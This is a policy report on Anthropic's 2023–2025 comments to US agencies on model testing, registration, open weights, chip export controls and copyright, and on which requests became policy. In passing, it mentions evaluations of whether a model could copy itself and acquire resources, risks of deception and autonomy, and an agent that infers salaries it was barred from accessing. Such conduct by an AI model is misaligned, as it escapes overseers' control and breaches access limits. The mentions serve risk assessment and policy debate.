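# Anthropic's comments to US agencies, 2023–2025: what it asked for, what changed and what became policy

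## What Anthropic filed, with whom, and how to compare the filings

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, founded in 2021, that develops the Claude language models. Between June 2023 and April 2025, it sent written comments to at least five US federal bodies that had asked for public views on aspects of AI policy. The comments cover subjects including the testing of advanced models, copyright, and the sale of AI chips abroad. Each filing is dated and addressed to a particular agency, so readers can check what Anthropic asked the government for at different times, whether its position changed, and how much of what it asked for became policy.

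A public comment is a letter that anyone may send to an agency that has asked for views. The agency publishes its questions and a deadline in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It opens a numbered file, called a docket, for the replies and normally puts them online. Companies, trade associations, academics and private citizens all write in.

What an agency does after receiving comments depends on the kind of notice it issued. With a request for comment (or "for information"), the agency is only collecting views, and it may follow up with a report, a plan, a rule or nothing. In a rulemaking, the agency usually publishes a proposed rule, has to consider the comments and respond to the significant ones, and then issues a final rule with the force of law. With an interim final rule, it issues the rule first and takes comments afterwards. Congress exempted export controls from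 most of these procedures, so the agency in charge of them invites comments by choice. Only one of Anthropic's five filings, the one on chip exports, concerned a rule. The other four went to agencies that were still collecting views.

### The agencies and their powers

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advises the President on telecommunications and internet policy. It can recommend measures but cannot order AI companies to adopt them. In spring 2023 it asked how to make AI systems accountable, and Anthropic replied in June with its *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, which answers eleven of the agency's numbered questions. NTIA had no power to impose much of what Anthropic wanted, such as mandatory outside testing before a model's release. Anthropic seems to have understood this, since it wrote that NTIA could act as a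 coordinating body working with other agencies. Finding out what happened to those requests therefore requires checking presidential orders and other agencies' documents as well as NTIA's own.

One of those other agencies, also in the Commerce Department, is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its AI guidance is voluntary. In December 2023, NIST (2023) asked for help with several tasks from a new presidential order, including guidelines for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. NIST's list of the replies has about 240 entries, including one from Anthropic dated 2 February 2024, the deadline. NIST (2024) reported that the replies had informed three of the draft documents it released that spring, including one on the risks of generative AI.

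The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a third Commerce agency, decides which goods and technologies need an export licence. Its rules are binding, and exporters who break them face penalties. In January 2025 it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an interim final rule usually called the Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into tiers, capped their purchases of advanced AI chips and controlled the export of some model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model). Anthropic submitted its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 29 April, before the rule's implementation date of 15 May, and urged the government to keep and strengthen the rule. Anthropic publicised the filing the next day in a post, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025).

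The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) drafts plans for the President. A plan can set the direction for the whole executive branch, but agencies have to carry it out, and some parts may need money or legislation from Congress. In early 2025, OSTP asked what a national AI Action Plan should contain. Anthropic (2025) answered by email on 6 March and grouped its proposals under national security and economic prosperity.

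The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises legislators. Courts may find its opinions persuasive but need not follow them. The office opened its AI study in August 2023. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Issues Notice of Inquiry on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023), stated that the office would use the replies to advise Congress, inform its regulatory work, and offer information to the courts and the public. In a reply submitted by its deputy general counsel, Janel Thamkul, Anthropic (2023) argued that training a model on copyrighted text is lawful.

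| Date | Agency | Docket | What the agency asked | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | NTIA | NTIA-2023-0005 | Which policies would make AI systems accountable | 21 pages |
| 30 October 2023 | Copyright Office | 2023-6 | How copyright law applies to AI training and output, and whether new law or regulation is warranted | 13 pages, with cover |
| 2 February 2024 | NIST | NIST-2023-0009 | How NIST should carry out its tasks under Executive Order 14110 | At most 25 pages, NIST's limit |
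| 6 March 2025 | OSTP | None on the letter | Which actions the AI Action Plan should put first | 10 pages |
| 29 April 2025 | BIS | RIN 0694-AJ90 (a tracking number for the rule) | Comments on the Diffusion Rule | 13 pages |

### Dockets with no known Anthropic filing

The most conspicuous gap in Anthropic's filings is on open weights, meaning the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. In February 2024 NTIA opened a docket on the subject, NTIA-2023-0009, to prepare a report to the President. The docket closed on 27 March, and NTIA counted 332 written comments. No comment from Anthropic has turned up among them. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a selection of the company comments that includes none from Anthropic. Notes 30 to 167 of NTIA's report cite OpenAI but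 not Anthropic.

None of this is a roll-call of all 332, so it falls short of proof. Still, a submission from one of the leading developers, on a question this contested, would probably have left a trace in one of those places, and the likeliest reading is that Anthropic did not file. Its nearest statement is a post on its own website dated 25 March 2024, two days before the deadline, which takes up open models in the course of an argument for third-party testing. The post is good evidence of the company's view at the time. It is weaker evidence for comparisons, because Anthropic was choosing its own question. (The docket numbers invite a mix-up here: NIST-2023-0009, where Anthropic did file, differs from the open-weights docket only in the agency's initials.)

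It is less certain whether Anthropic commented on AI 800-1, NIST's draft guidance on misuse. The draft covered "dual-use foundation models", roughly, powerful general-purpose models that could also do serious harm. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) described the draft's contents as voluntary best practices for developers. NIST (2024) took comments until 9 September 2024 and released a second draft early in 2025. No Anthropic comment on either version has surfaced, but there is no list of commenters to check this against. NIST did list commenters for another draft, its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, and that list includes OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon but not Anthropic.

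No Anthropic filing has surfaced in the docket that OSTP opened in autumn 2025 on federal rules that hinder AI. The table may be incomplete, because agencies opened other AI dockets in these years, including one for a 2024 BIS proposal on reporting by AI developers, and Anthropic may have filed comments in some of them.

The table leaves out two documents that look like filings. In April 2023 Anthropic (2023) published a proposal for more AI staff at NIST, recommending 22 positions above the 2023 level, half of which NIST had already requested. Anthropic published this proposal to advocate for the staffing on its own initiative, though it pointed NTIA to the proposal two months later. In March 2026, after the period this report covers, Anthropic (2026) wrote to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about the security of AI agents.

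### The change of administration

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023, the date on Anthropic's copyright filing. The order gave federal agencies many assignments, which led to NIST's request for information, NTIA's open-weights docket and the misuse guidance. It also required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of training).

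President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty lost its basis, and so did the assignments, though some of the machinery kept turning for a while. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document*, the notice for the second draft of the misuse guidance, rested expressly on Executive Order 14110, yet its deadline was 15 March 2025, almost two months after the order had gone. (AISI is the US AI Safety Institute, the unit inside NIST that wrote the draft. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.)

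The agencies' questions changed along with the administration. In 2023, NTIA asked which accountability mechanisms were already in use and what stood in the way of independent audits. In early 2025, OSTP asked about priorities for keeping the United States ahead in AI. By that autumn, OSTP was asking the public to name federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" the technology, as quoted in Public Citizen's *Comment on OSTP's Request for Information* (2025).

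Anthropic adapted its language between its 2023 filing to NTIA and its March 2025 letter. The letter opens with support for American "dominance and leadership" in AI, a phrase with no counterpart in the earlier filing. It still includes government testing of models, but now as a matter of national security. The two documents differ greatly in tone, partly because they answered requests from different agencies.

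### Two tests

For that reason, a difference between two filings shows that Anthropic changed its position only if it gave different answers to comparable questions. If it raised an idea in one filing and left it out of the next, the omission does not count as a reversal.

Anthropic's comments on who owns AI-generated text show a modest change in position. In spring 2023 NTIA asked what part intellectual property rights play in AI accountability. Anthropic replied in June that copyright law had failed to keep pace with the technology, and that new laws "may be needed" to give ownership of AI-generated works to the developer, the user or both. In August the Copyright Office asked whether the Copyright Act already protects such works. Anthropic replied at the end of October that existing doctrine could deal with the issues "without need for any change in the law". The replies can be compared,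 even though one concerns who owns a work and the other whether anyone can, because both address whether AI output calls for new legislation. Anthropic leaned toward new laws in June and against them in October. The change is modest because the June reply said only that new laws "may" be needed.

In 2023 Anthropic asked the government to have developers register large training runs before starting them. Its letter to OSTP contains neither this request nor any argument against it. OSTP had not asked about registration, so there are no two answers to compare. But OSTP did let respondents choose their own priorities. Readers can therefore reasonably infer that Anthropic did not consider registration among the most important things to ask of this administration, but not that it had come to oppose the idea.

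Some recommendations did not change between filings. For example, Anthropic made the same recommendation on small chip orders, in almost the same words, to OSTP in March 2025 and to BIS in April.

The other test is whether a request became policy, which it did only if the official text contains it. Whether the policy lasted is a separate question. For example, Anthropic suggested the 10^26 figure to NTIA as a reporting threshold four months before it appeared in the executive order, and the threshold lapsed with the order in January 2025.

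Even an exact match between a request and a later policy does not prove influence. In March 2025 Anthropic asked for export controls on the H20, an Nvidia chip designed for sale to China, and by the end of April it was applauding the administration for restricting the chip. The dates are equally consistent with the letter having helped and with officials having already been moving toward restricting the chip.

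The same caution applies to Anthropic's own account of its record. When the White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its response to OSTP. That may accurately describe the overlap, but OSTP had received more than 10,000 responses, and Anthropic was far from alone in asking for measures such as faster permits for power plants and data centres. Showing influence would require further evidence, such as a citation in the official text, a distinctive phrase carried over, or testimony from the officials who drafted it.

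## Licensing, registration and safety testing of advanced models

Governments can place several kinds of duty on the developers of advanced models. The mildest is disclosure, which lets a company build and release what it likes but requires it to tell officials or the public how it tested the model. Under pre-registration, the company also has to tell the government about a large training run before starting, but doesn't need approval. Mandatory testing is stricter and requires the company to put a model through set tests, usually before release. Developer licensing is the strictest, because the company needs the government's permission to train or release a model.

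In June 2023 Anthropic asked NTIA for disclosure, pre-registration, mandatory testing and some measures close to licensing. In its March 2025 comments to OSTP, it did not ask for any of these as an immediate requirement.

### The June 2023 proposals

Anthropic proposed to NTIA that each developer pre-register large training runs in a confidential registry kept by its home government. An entry could give the model's size and type, the total computing power, the expected completion date, a safety plan with a risk assessment, the procedures for monitoring and halting the run, and the names of the people responsible. Anthropic suggested a cutoff of 10^26 FLOP, which it called "a plausible bar for now". It argued that regulators should know early about larger models because new abilities, sometimes unforeseen, tend to emerge in them. The law would have to require that the entries be kept secret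 and protected from theft.

Anthropic published a summary of the filing, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, the same week. The filing's heading "Require pre-registration" became "Establish pre-registration" in the summary, but the registry described under it was the same.

The second large proposal was to require external red teaming, in which outsiders attack an advanced system to find its flaws before the developer can release it. NIST could run the tests centrally, or researchers could run them through remote access to the model. Anthropic added that the requirement should not take effect until there were good outside testers, since almost everyone with the necessary skill worked at the AI companies.

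Since November 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had been testing whether Anthropic's model could "survive and spread", meaning copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Anthropic concluded from this experience that testers with only an ordinary customer's access will miss some of what a model can do, because a model can often do new tasks after fine-tuning (further training on data for a particular job). In its view, auditors therefore need to fine-tune the model themselves, preferably through an interface that hides the weights from them.

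Anthropic also wanted research to establish a risk threshold. The government could then require every model to be evaluated against it. Existing safety standards would probably be enough for models below the threshold. If a model exceeded it and the safeguards were inadequate, deployment would stop, regulators would be notified immediately, and the model would stay unreleased until someone had determined what protections it needed.

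Anthropic said more tentatively that the government "could also explore" other ideas, including safety verification of large new training runs, remote or on-site compliance audits, and enforcement against developers who broke the rules.

### Was this licensing under another name?

In May 2023, a month before the filing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Anthropic did not propose a developer licence by that name. Its proposal may have amounted to one, depending on who would have made the decisions, but the filing is unclear about that.

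Anthropic's proposal mostly didn't require developers to get government permission before training a model. A developer that registered a training run could start it without waiting for a reply. That would change if the government made "safety verification" a condition of starting, but Anthropic didn't say what verification would involve or what would happen if a developer failed it.

The release requirements look much more like a licence. A company could not release an advanced model without external red teaming and, above the risk threshold, adequate safeguards. If a public body judges whether the safeguards are adequate, the company in effect needs that body's permission. But Anthropic wrote of notifying regulators after a halt, which suggests that the developer might stop first and the regulator review afterwards. It also allowed for red teaming by independent researchers, who have no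 power to approve or block a release. The proposal is probably best described as a testing regime that would have become licensing for the most dangerous models if the government had made the final decision on safeguards.

The filing also argues both for and against compute thresholds. Asked how accountability measures should vary with risk, Anthropic opposed size or compute thresholds because they go out of date quickly, and said that regulation should be based on what a model can do. But in two other answers it proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, first to trigger a new round of audits and then as the cutoff for the registry.

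These positions can be partly reconciled. Anthropic called compute a rough, temporary proxy, to be used until better capability tests existed. A registry that opens before training can hardly use anything else, because there is no model yet to test. Officials would use compute to decide which training runs to examine, and capability to decide which rules applied. The audit trigger is harder to defend this way, because at least a partly trained model exists by then. Anthropic defended it only by saying that the available tests were poor, which it argued at greater length a few months later in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023).

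### From a mandate to a condition

Axios (2024) reported that Anthropic, in its February 2024 reply to NIST, wanted the agency to spend its "limited resources" on a robust, standardised benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common way of scoring) for generative AI. The reported request did not include a mandate, but this is weak evidence of Anthropic's position on mandates because NIST's guidance is voluntary.

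Anthropic had already made a similar request in April 2023, when its staffing proposal, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, asked Congress to give NIST's AI work $15 million more than the year before. It argued in part that NIST could build a voluntary testbed for language models like the one it already ran for face recognition. Anthropic has asked for better public measurement of AI more consistently than for anything else, before, during and after the period when it also wanted mandates.

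By March 2024, Anthropic was describing a narrower mandate, further in the future. In its website post *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), it wrote that it expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement for widely deploying AI models. It argued that self-governance was not enough because private companies were making the decisions alone, and it pointed to food, medicine, cars and aircraft as industries where testing regimes are normal.

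The scheme it sketched had two stages. A fast, broad automated test would err toward false alarms, and any model it flagged would then get a slower examination by experts. Companies would do practice runs first. Private firms and universities would do much of the testing, and government agencies would handle a small number of tests, such as those for national security. The law would require tests only where companies had poor incentives to police themselves and the gain in public safety outweighed the burden.

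Anthropic called this approach "minimal viable policy". It reasoned that regulation is costly for both regulators and those they regulate, and that rules are hard to remove once passed. It also worried that an expensive regime would favour large companies over small ones. That concern is reasonable, though awkward coming from a large company. Anthropic proposed testing only "the most computationally-intensive, large-scale systems", this time without the earlier objections to using compute.

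Anthropic was no longer asking for a registry by then, but this is weak evidence that it had changed its mind. The executive order of October 2023 had already created a reporting requirement that served much the same purpose, so Anthropic had little reason to ask for a registry. This does not explain why Anthropic did not ask OSTP to restore the requirement in March 2025, when the order was no longer in force.

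Anthropic asked the administration to keep AISI and its testing agreements with companies, have NIST develop national security evaluations with the intelligence and defence agencies, secure classified computing facilities, and build a team with both technical and security expertise. These measures would let the government quickly assess any powerful model, foreign or domestic.

Anthropic mentioned a testing requirement in one sentence. It wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them, but that the government first needed the means to produce and assess that evidence.

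| Duty | June 2023, to NTIA | March 2024, on its website | March 2025, to OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of tests | Required | No general duty proposed | Encouraged |
| Pre-registration | Required, from about 10^26 FLOP | Absent | Absent |
| Testing | By outsiders, required before release | By third parties, expected to become law | By developers, required if evidence shows critical national security risk |
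| Halt to release | Above a risk threshold, if safeguards are inadequate | Implied, if wide release depends on the tests | Absent |

Anthropic's position on timing changed less than it may seem, since in 2023 it also wanted testing capacity in place before testing became mandatory. By 2025, however, the requirement it proposed was no longer certain to follow and depended on what the government found. The requirement had also narrowed from red teaming by outsiders to testing by the developer, with outside testing left to voluntary agreements.

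In the same letter, Anthropic told OSTP that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. This evidence might have supported a firmer request, but Anthropic evidently did not think it met the company's own condition for a legal duty, and did not say what would.

Anthropic's position on disclosure changed less consistently. In 2023 it wanted companies to be required to disclose their evaluation methods and results, at least to officials. In its March 2025 letter to OSTP, it asked the administration to find ways to "encourage" companies to share more. Yet later that month, responding to a draft report from a California working group, it pointed out that no rule required frontier companies to have a safety policy or to document their tests publicly, and wrote that government could improve matters in a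 "light-touch way". By July it was calling for transparency requirements in a single national standard. Anthropic therefore seems to have softened its wording for OSTP.

According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), Google used the same consultation to ask for an approach based on existing regulations and for federal law to override state AI laws. Although Anthropic had retreated a long way from its 2023 position, it was still more open to new duties than Google.

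### Which dangers the tests were for

The dangers that Anthropic named also changed. Its 2023 summary of recommendations listed deception and autonomy as the critical risks, and both concern what a model might do without anyone intending it. Misuse also appeared in the filing but was not the main focus. Anthropic suggested testing whether a model could design weapons or launch cyberattacks, as well as whether it could upload itself to the internet and earn money.

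The March 2024 post covered national security misuse, election integrity and discrimination. It also described possible accidents, such as a model inserting vulnerabilities into code it was asked to write, or taking steps in a long task that go against what people intended.

In March 2025 Anthropic emphasized biological weapons, cyberattacks and China. Its main example was DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. In early tests, R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, though Anthropic did not find the model itself dangerous to national security.

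A bot reposted Anthropic's summary of its recommendations on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI safety write. One commenter was disappointed that the summary had plenty about misuse and beating China but "nothing about accident/systematic risks". The commenter wanted Anthropic to say that AI could go badly wrong even if nobody meant harm, and that the remedy might be to change which AI gets built as well as testing it afterwards.

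The criticism is nearly right, but the full letter does have one request that bears on the problem, at the end of a list about protecting AI companies from theft and misuse. Anthropic asked for the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study security measures that might become necessary "to ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act with considerable independence. A study is a small request, and its place at the end of the list suggests that Anthropic was not pressing it.

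Anthropic returned to the risk of accidents a year later, in its March 2026 reply to CAISI about AI agents. It began its account of the risks with agents that do harm even though nobody has hacked or misused them. In one example, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters it is allowed to read.

Anthropic also complained that NIST's guidance had no category for accidental harm. The draft on misuse expressly excluded it, and the 2024 profile of generative AI risks mentioned misaligned goals in its first draft but not in the final version. Anthropic proposed shared terminology and better measurement, and warned against "overly prescriptive approaches". It did not renew its 2023 call for mandates, even though accidents were again central to its comments.

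### What became of the requests

NTIA's consultation drew 1,450 comments, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*. In its March 2024 accountability report, NTIA recommended that agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk AI where needed, and that the government keep registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits. This supported Anthropic's position on outside testing in principle, but NTIA's registries would have recorded systems already in use, whereas Anthropic had proposed registering training runs before they began.

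The closest match to the 2023 filing was the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110. Developers had to report current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and the results of red teaming. The usual threshold was 10^26 FLOP, but it was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Because the duty covered planned training, it worked much like pre-registration. It stopped well short of Anthropic's other proposals. Companies had to share safety test results with the government, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in its coverage of a later order. But they did not have to bring in outside testers, and a bad result did not block a release.

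In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Every quarter, companies would have had to report whether they were carrying out a training run above the threshold or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report too. The order was revoked in January 2025, and BIS never issued a final rule.

Voluntary testing lasted better. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports that AISI signed agreements in August 2024 that gave it access to the two companies' new models before and after release. Anthropic later asked the new administration to preserve these agreements. AISI's new name, CAISI, left out the word "safety", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation pursued under the guise of national security. But CAISI remained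 responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Anthropic got most of what it had asked for on testing.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed the arrangement. It gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers, and supported research on how to measure AI systems. Anthropic welcomed this, along with the plan's support for research on interpretability and on keeping AI systems under control, but said it would have liked more on transparency. The plan did not require developers to test their models or publish results.

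NIST moved towards the common measurements that Anthropic had wanted in 2024. THE Journal's *NIST Introduces National Generative AI Testing Program* (2024) reported the launch of an evaluation programme that spring. In early 2026, NIST sought comments on a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. The guide covers how to run such tests well but does not set the single standard benchmark that Anthropic requested.

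In 2026 the voluntary system grew. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the government examine early versions of their models before release, with CAISI leading the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June led to a framework for federal review of frontier systems, also voluntary, which the administration kept confidential. Advocates objected to the secrecy in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to the President in September. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

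Later that month the White House announced a nonbinding accord with leading AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented it as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set the first deadlines under the accord, four in all according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

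Reuters reported that the companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

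Anthropic asked for outside auditors in its 2023 filing, and the accord brings that request closer to practice than any earlier federal measure did. But a company that misses the deadline will have broken a promise to the White House, not a law, and the accord does not require an auditor's approval before a model is released. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of both open and closed models, which is closer to what the company told NTIA in 2023 than to what it told OSTP in 2025.

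## Open model weights and export controls

An organisation that wants a powerful AI model can build one, which takes thousands of advanced chips, or run one that somebody else has built, which takes a copy of the weights and far fewer chips. Export controls mostly govern access to chips, and rules on open release govern access to weights, so both help decide who can build or run a powerful model. They also affect each other. If an American company posts its best weights online, keeping chips from a Chinese laboratory sets it back much less than US officials hoped.

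Anthropic has asked for testing and for export controls on some model weights, and says it has never asked for a ban on open release. A ban would forbid developers from publishing weights, whatever the model can do, while a mandatory test would block only the models that fail it. An export control would require a licence to send weights abroad. If it covered weights that developers publish, it would come close to a ban, because people in any country can download them.

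### The March 2024 argument on open models

Anthropic's fullest statement on open weights in these years is its March 2024 post on third-party testing. Anthropic began by crediting open publication with much of the progress in AI and noting that open systems let more people experiment and find weaknesses. It judged that the vast majority of existing systems, "perhaps even all of them", were safe to release openly.

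The case for restriction depends on whether more capable models turn out to enable serious harm or risk catastrophic accidents, which Anthropic called "a key and unresolved point". If they did, developers would have to change what they release openly at the frontier.

Anthropic then considered what a developer can do once it discovers a serious misuse. A company that keeps its weights private can add classifiers, which detect and block attempts at the misuse. It can also limit fine-tuning to customers who have verified their identity and agreed not to train the model for that purpose. A company that publishes its weights has neither option. It would have to train the model to resist the misuse even after someone fine-tunes it to remove that resistance. Anthropic admitted that this would be very costly but thought it necessary.

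Anthropic wrote that it was "not an impartial actor", since it mainly develops proprietary systems, and that it lacked the legitimacy to set rules for open ones. It wanted trusted third parties to define a narrow set of serious, unacceptable misuses and to test both open and closed models. It also conceded that its ideas about open models were prone to regulatory capture, in which a rich company shapes the rules to its own advantage.

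The test could still amount to a ban on open models with dangerous abilities. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) pointed out four months later that people can strip the safeguards from an open model by fine-tuning it and then share the altered version, and the developer cannot take the weights back. If nobody knows how to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, every open model with a dangerous ability will fail the test, while a closed model with the same ability could pass because of its filters. Companies such as Anthropic would then face less competition from open models.

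Anthropic answers that outsiders would set the test and that most models would pass it. This is persuasive for weaker models, because a model that can't help anyone make a weapon needs no safeguard against doing so, but it is less persuasive for stronger ones. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei also pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open models safer. Until such a method works, the test would forbid the open release of any model that fails it, however careful its developer. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on how narrow the list of misuses stays.

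### What the government decided about open models

NTIA's July 2024 report recommended no immediate restrictions. It found too little evidence to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to gather evidence, including through mandatory audits where appropriate, and to track how long open models take to match the leading proprietary ones. It also advised the government to be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. NTIA judged open models by their "marginal risk", meaning the risk they add to what closed models and other existing technologies already pose.

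Anthropic and NTIA both made restrictions depend on evidence. Anthropic was more specific about what a developer would have to do, and NTIA about what the government should monitor. NTIA acknowledged a weakness in its own approach, that evidence of danger might appear only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model. This is a good argument for testing before release, since nobody can recall published weights, but NTIA did not recommend requiring a test before release.

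In March 2025, Anthropic told OSTP that DeepSeek R1 readily answered questions about biological weapons. It asked that the government be able to quickly evaluate any model "released onto the open internet", foreign or domestic, but did not ask for limits on open release. An evaluation of a Chinese model would normally come after release, so it could warn officials but could not stop people from obtaining the weights.

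In its April filing to BIS, Anthropic used the same model to argue for chip controls. It quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had named the embargo on advanced chips as a constraint and said that Chinese laboratories might need up to four times the computing power to match American results. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls covered them, so in Anthropic's reading, R1 showed what a company could achieve with chips acquired before the restrictions.

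The AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured open models. Under the plan, developers would decide whether to release weights, and the government would create a supportive environment for those who did. In its published response, Anthropic praised some parts of the plan and criticised others but did not mention open models. This is weak evidence that Anthropic did not want a ban, since a company that wanted one would have had an obvious reason to object.

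### From tracking chips to denying them

Anthropic's first proposals on chips and weights, made to NTIA in June 2023, were about record-keeping. It suggested that the government might explore a registry of who transfers and uses the most advanced AI chips, and might also track exports of weights and code for models above some level of capability. These records were meant to let regulators check that developers were following safety standards. Anthropic warned that a badly designed system could invade privacy or make American companies less competitive.

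By March 2025 the purpose had become keeping advanced computing away from China. Anthropic first asked OSTP to control the H20, the Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for initially training a model but very good at generating text. Text generation had become more important because of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. A chip that generates text quickly therefore helps improve models as well as run them.

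Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of chip smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The agreement would require these countries to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

Anthropic also asked for a lower limit on the chip orders that buyers in Tier 2 could place without a licence. Tier 2 was the Diffusion Rule's middle tier and included most countries. The limit was about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, and orders within it did not count towards the rule's caps. Smugglers could split a large purchase into several orders just below the limit. Anthropic left the new figure to the government's End-User Review Committee.

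In the letter, Anthropic also asked for more money for BIS to enforce the controls, and for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". It did not say which weights.

The April filing to BIS repeated most of this, but Anthropic now urged the administration to keep the Diffusion Rule in force while revising it, because Chinese firms were stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline. It also added "remote access compute" to the problems the agreements should address. A Chinese company can, for example, rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China.

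One of Anthropic's proposed changes would have loosened the rule by letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centres and good technology controls change tiers and buy more chips. The agreements, which in March had been purely a restriction, would also have given these countries a way to do so.

Anthropic also made an economic argument in the filing. It wrote that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build the necessary data centres both in the United States and abroad, and that caps on foreign purchases would keep construction at home. It added that American laboratories were short of computing power. Anthropic is one of those laboratories, so it stood to gain if foreign customers could buy less. That is a reason to check the evidence, though it does not refute Anthropic's security argument.

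Nvidia mocked some of that evidence. Anthropic wrote in its public summary of the filing that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" this way, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning 'Tall Tales' About Chip Restrictions*.

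Both stories came from press reports, but Nvidia had reason to question their relevance. The baby bump story, according to the source Anthropic cited, involved about 200 Intel processors for ordinary personal computers. Another of Anthropic's examples involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each, whereas an H100 costs about $23,500 by Anthropic's figures. These cases show that people smuggle chips, but they are weak evidence that AI hardware is smuggled in bulk. A case in Singapore is better evidence, and Nvidia's joke about lobsters does not address it. According to the filing, prosecutors there alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

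### What became of the export requests

The Diffusion Rule already contained a control on weights when Anthropic asked for one. The law firm Hogan Lovells described it as a new worldwide control on the weights of advanced models. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and exempted published weights. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that one reason for leaving open models out is that nobody can contain weights after publication. Anthropic's support for the rule therefore did not imply support for a ban on open release.

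In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to the law firm Steptoe, the administration promised "much simpler" guidance in its place. A year later, Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance still referred to a "non-enforcement policy", and in June 2026 Reddie wrote that BIS was not enforcing the control on weights. Anthropic had argued against this outcome two weeks before the announcement. Its requests about the tiers and the 1,700-chip threshold became moot because both were part of the abandoned rule.

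Older export controls stayed in force. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to another country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig stressed that this requirement had never lapsed.

The government never adopted a general requirement for agreements above 50,000 chips, but it negotiated with individual countries, including the United Arab Emirates, which promised in May 2025 to guard against the diversion of American technology. The Action Plan did call for more enforcement, and Congress raised BIS's budget for 2026, though Anthropic was only one of many asking for the increase.

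The administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025, as Anthropic wanted, but reversed itself about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Anthropic objected to the reversal in its response to the Action Plan, which had itself called denying adversaries advanced computing a matter of national security. Anthropic conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but said no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. Memory bandwidth limits how much computing a model can do while working on an answer, and newer models improve when they can do more.

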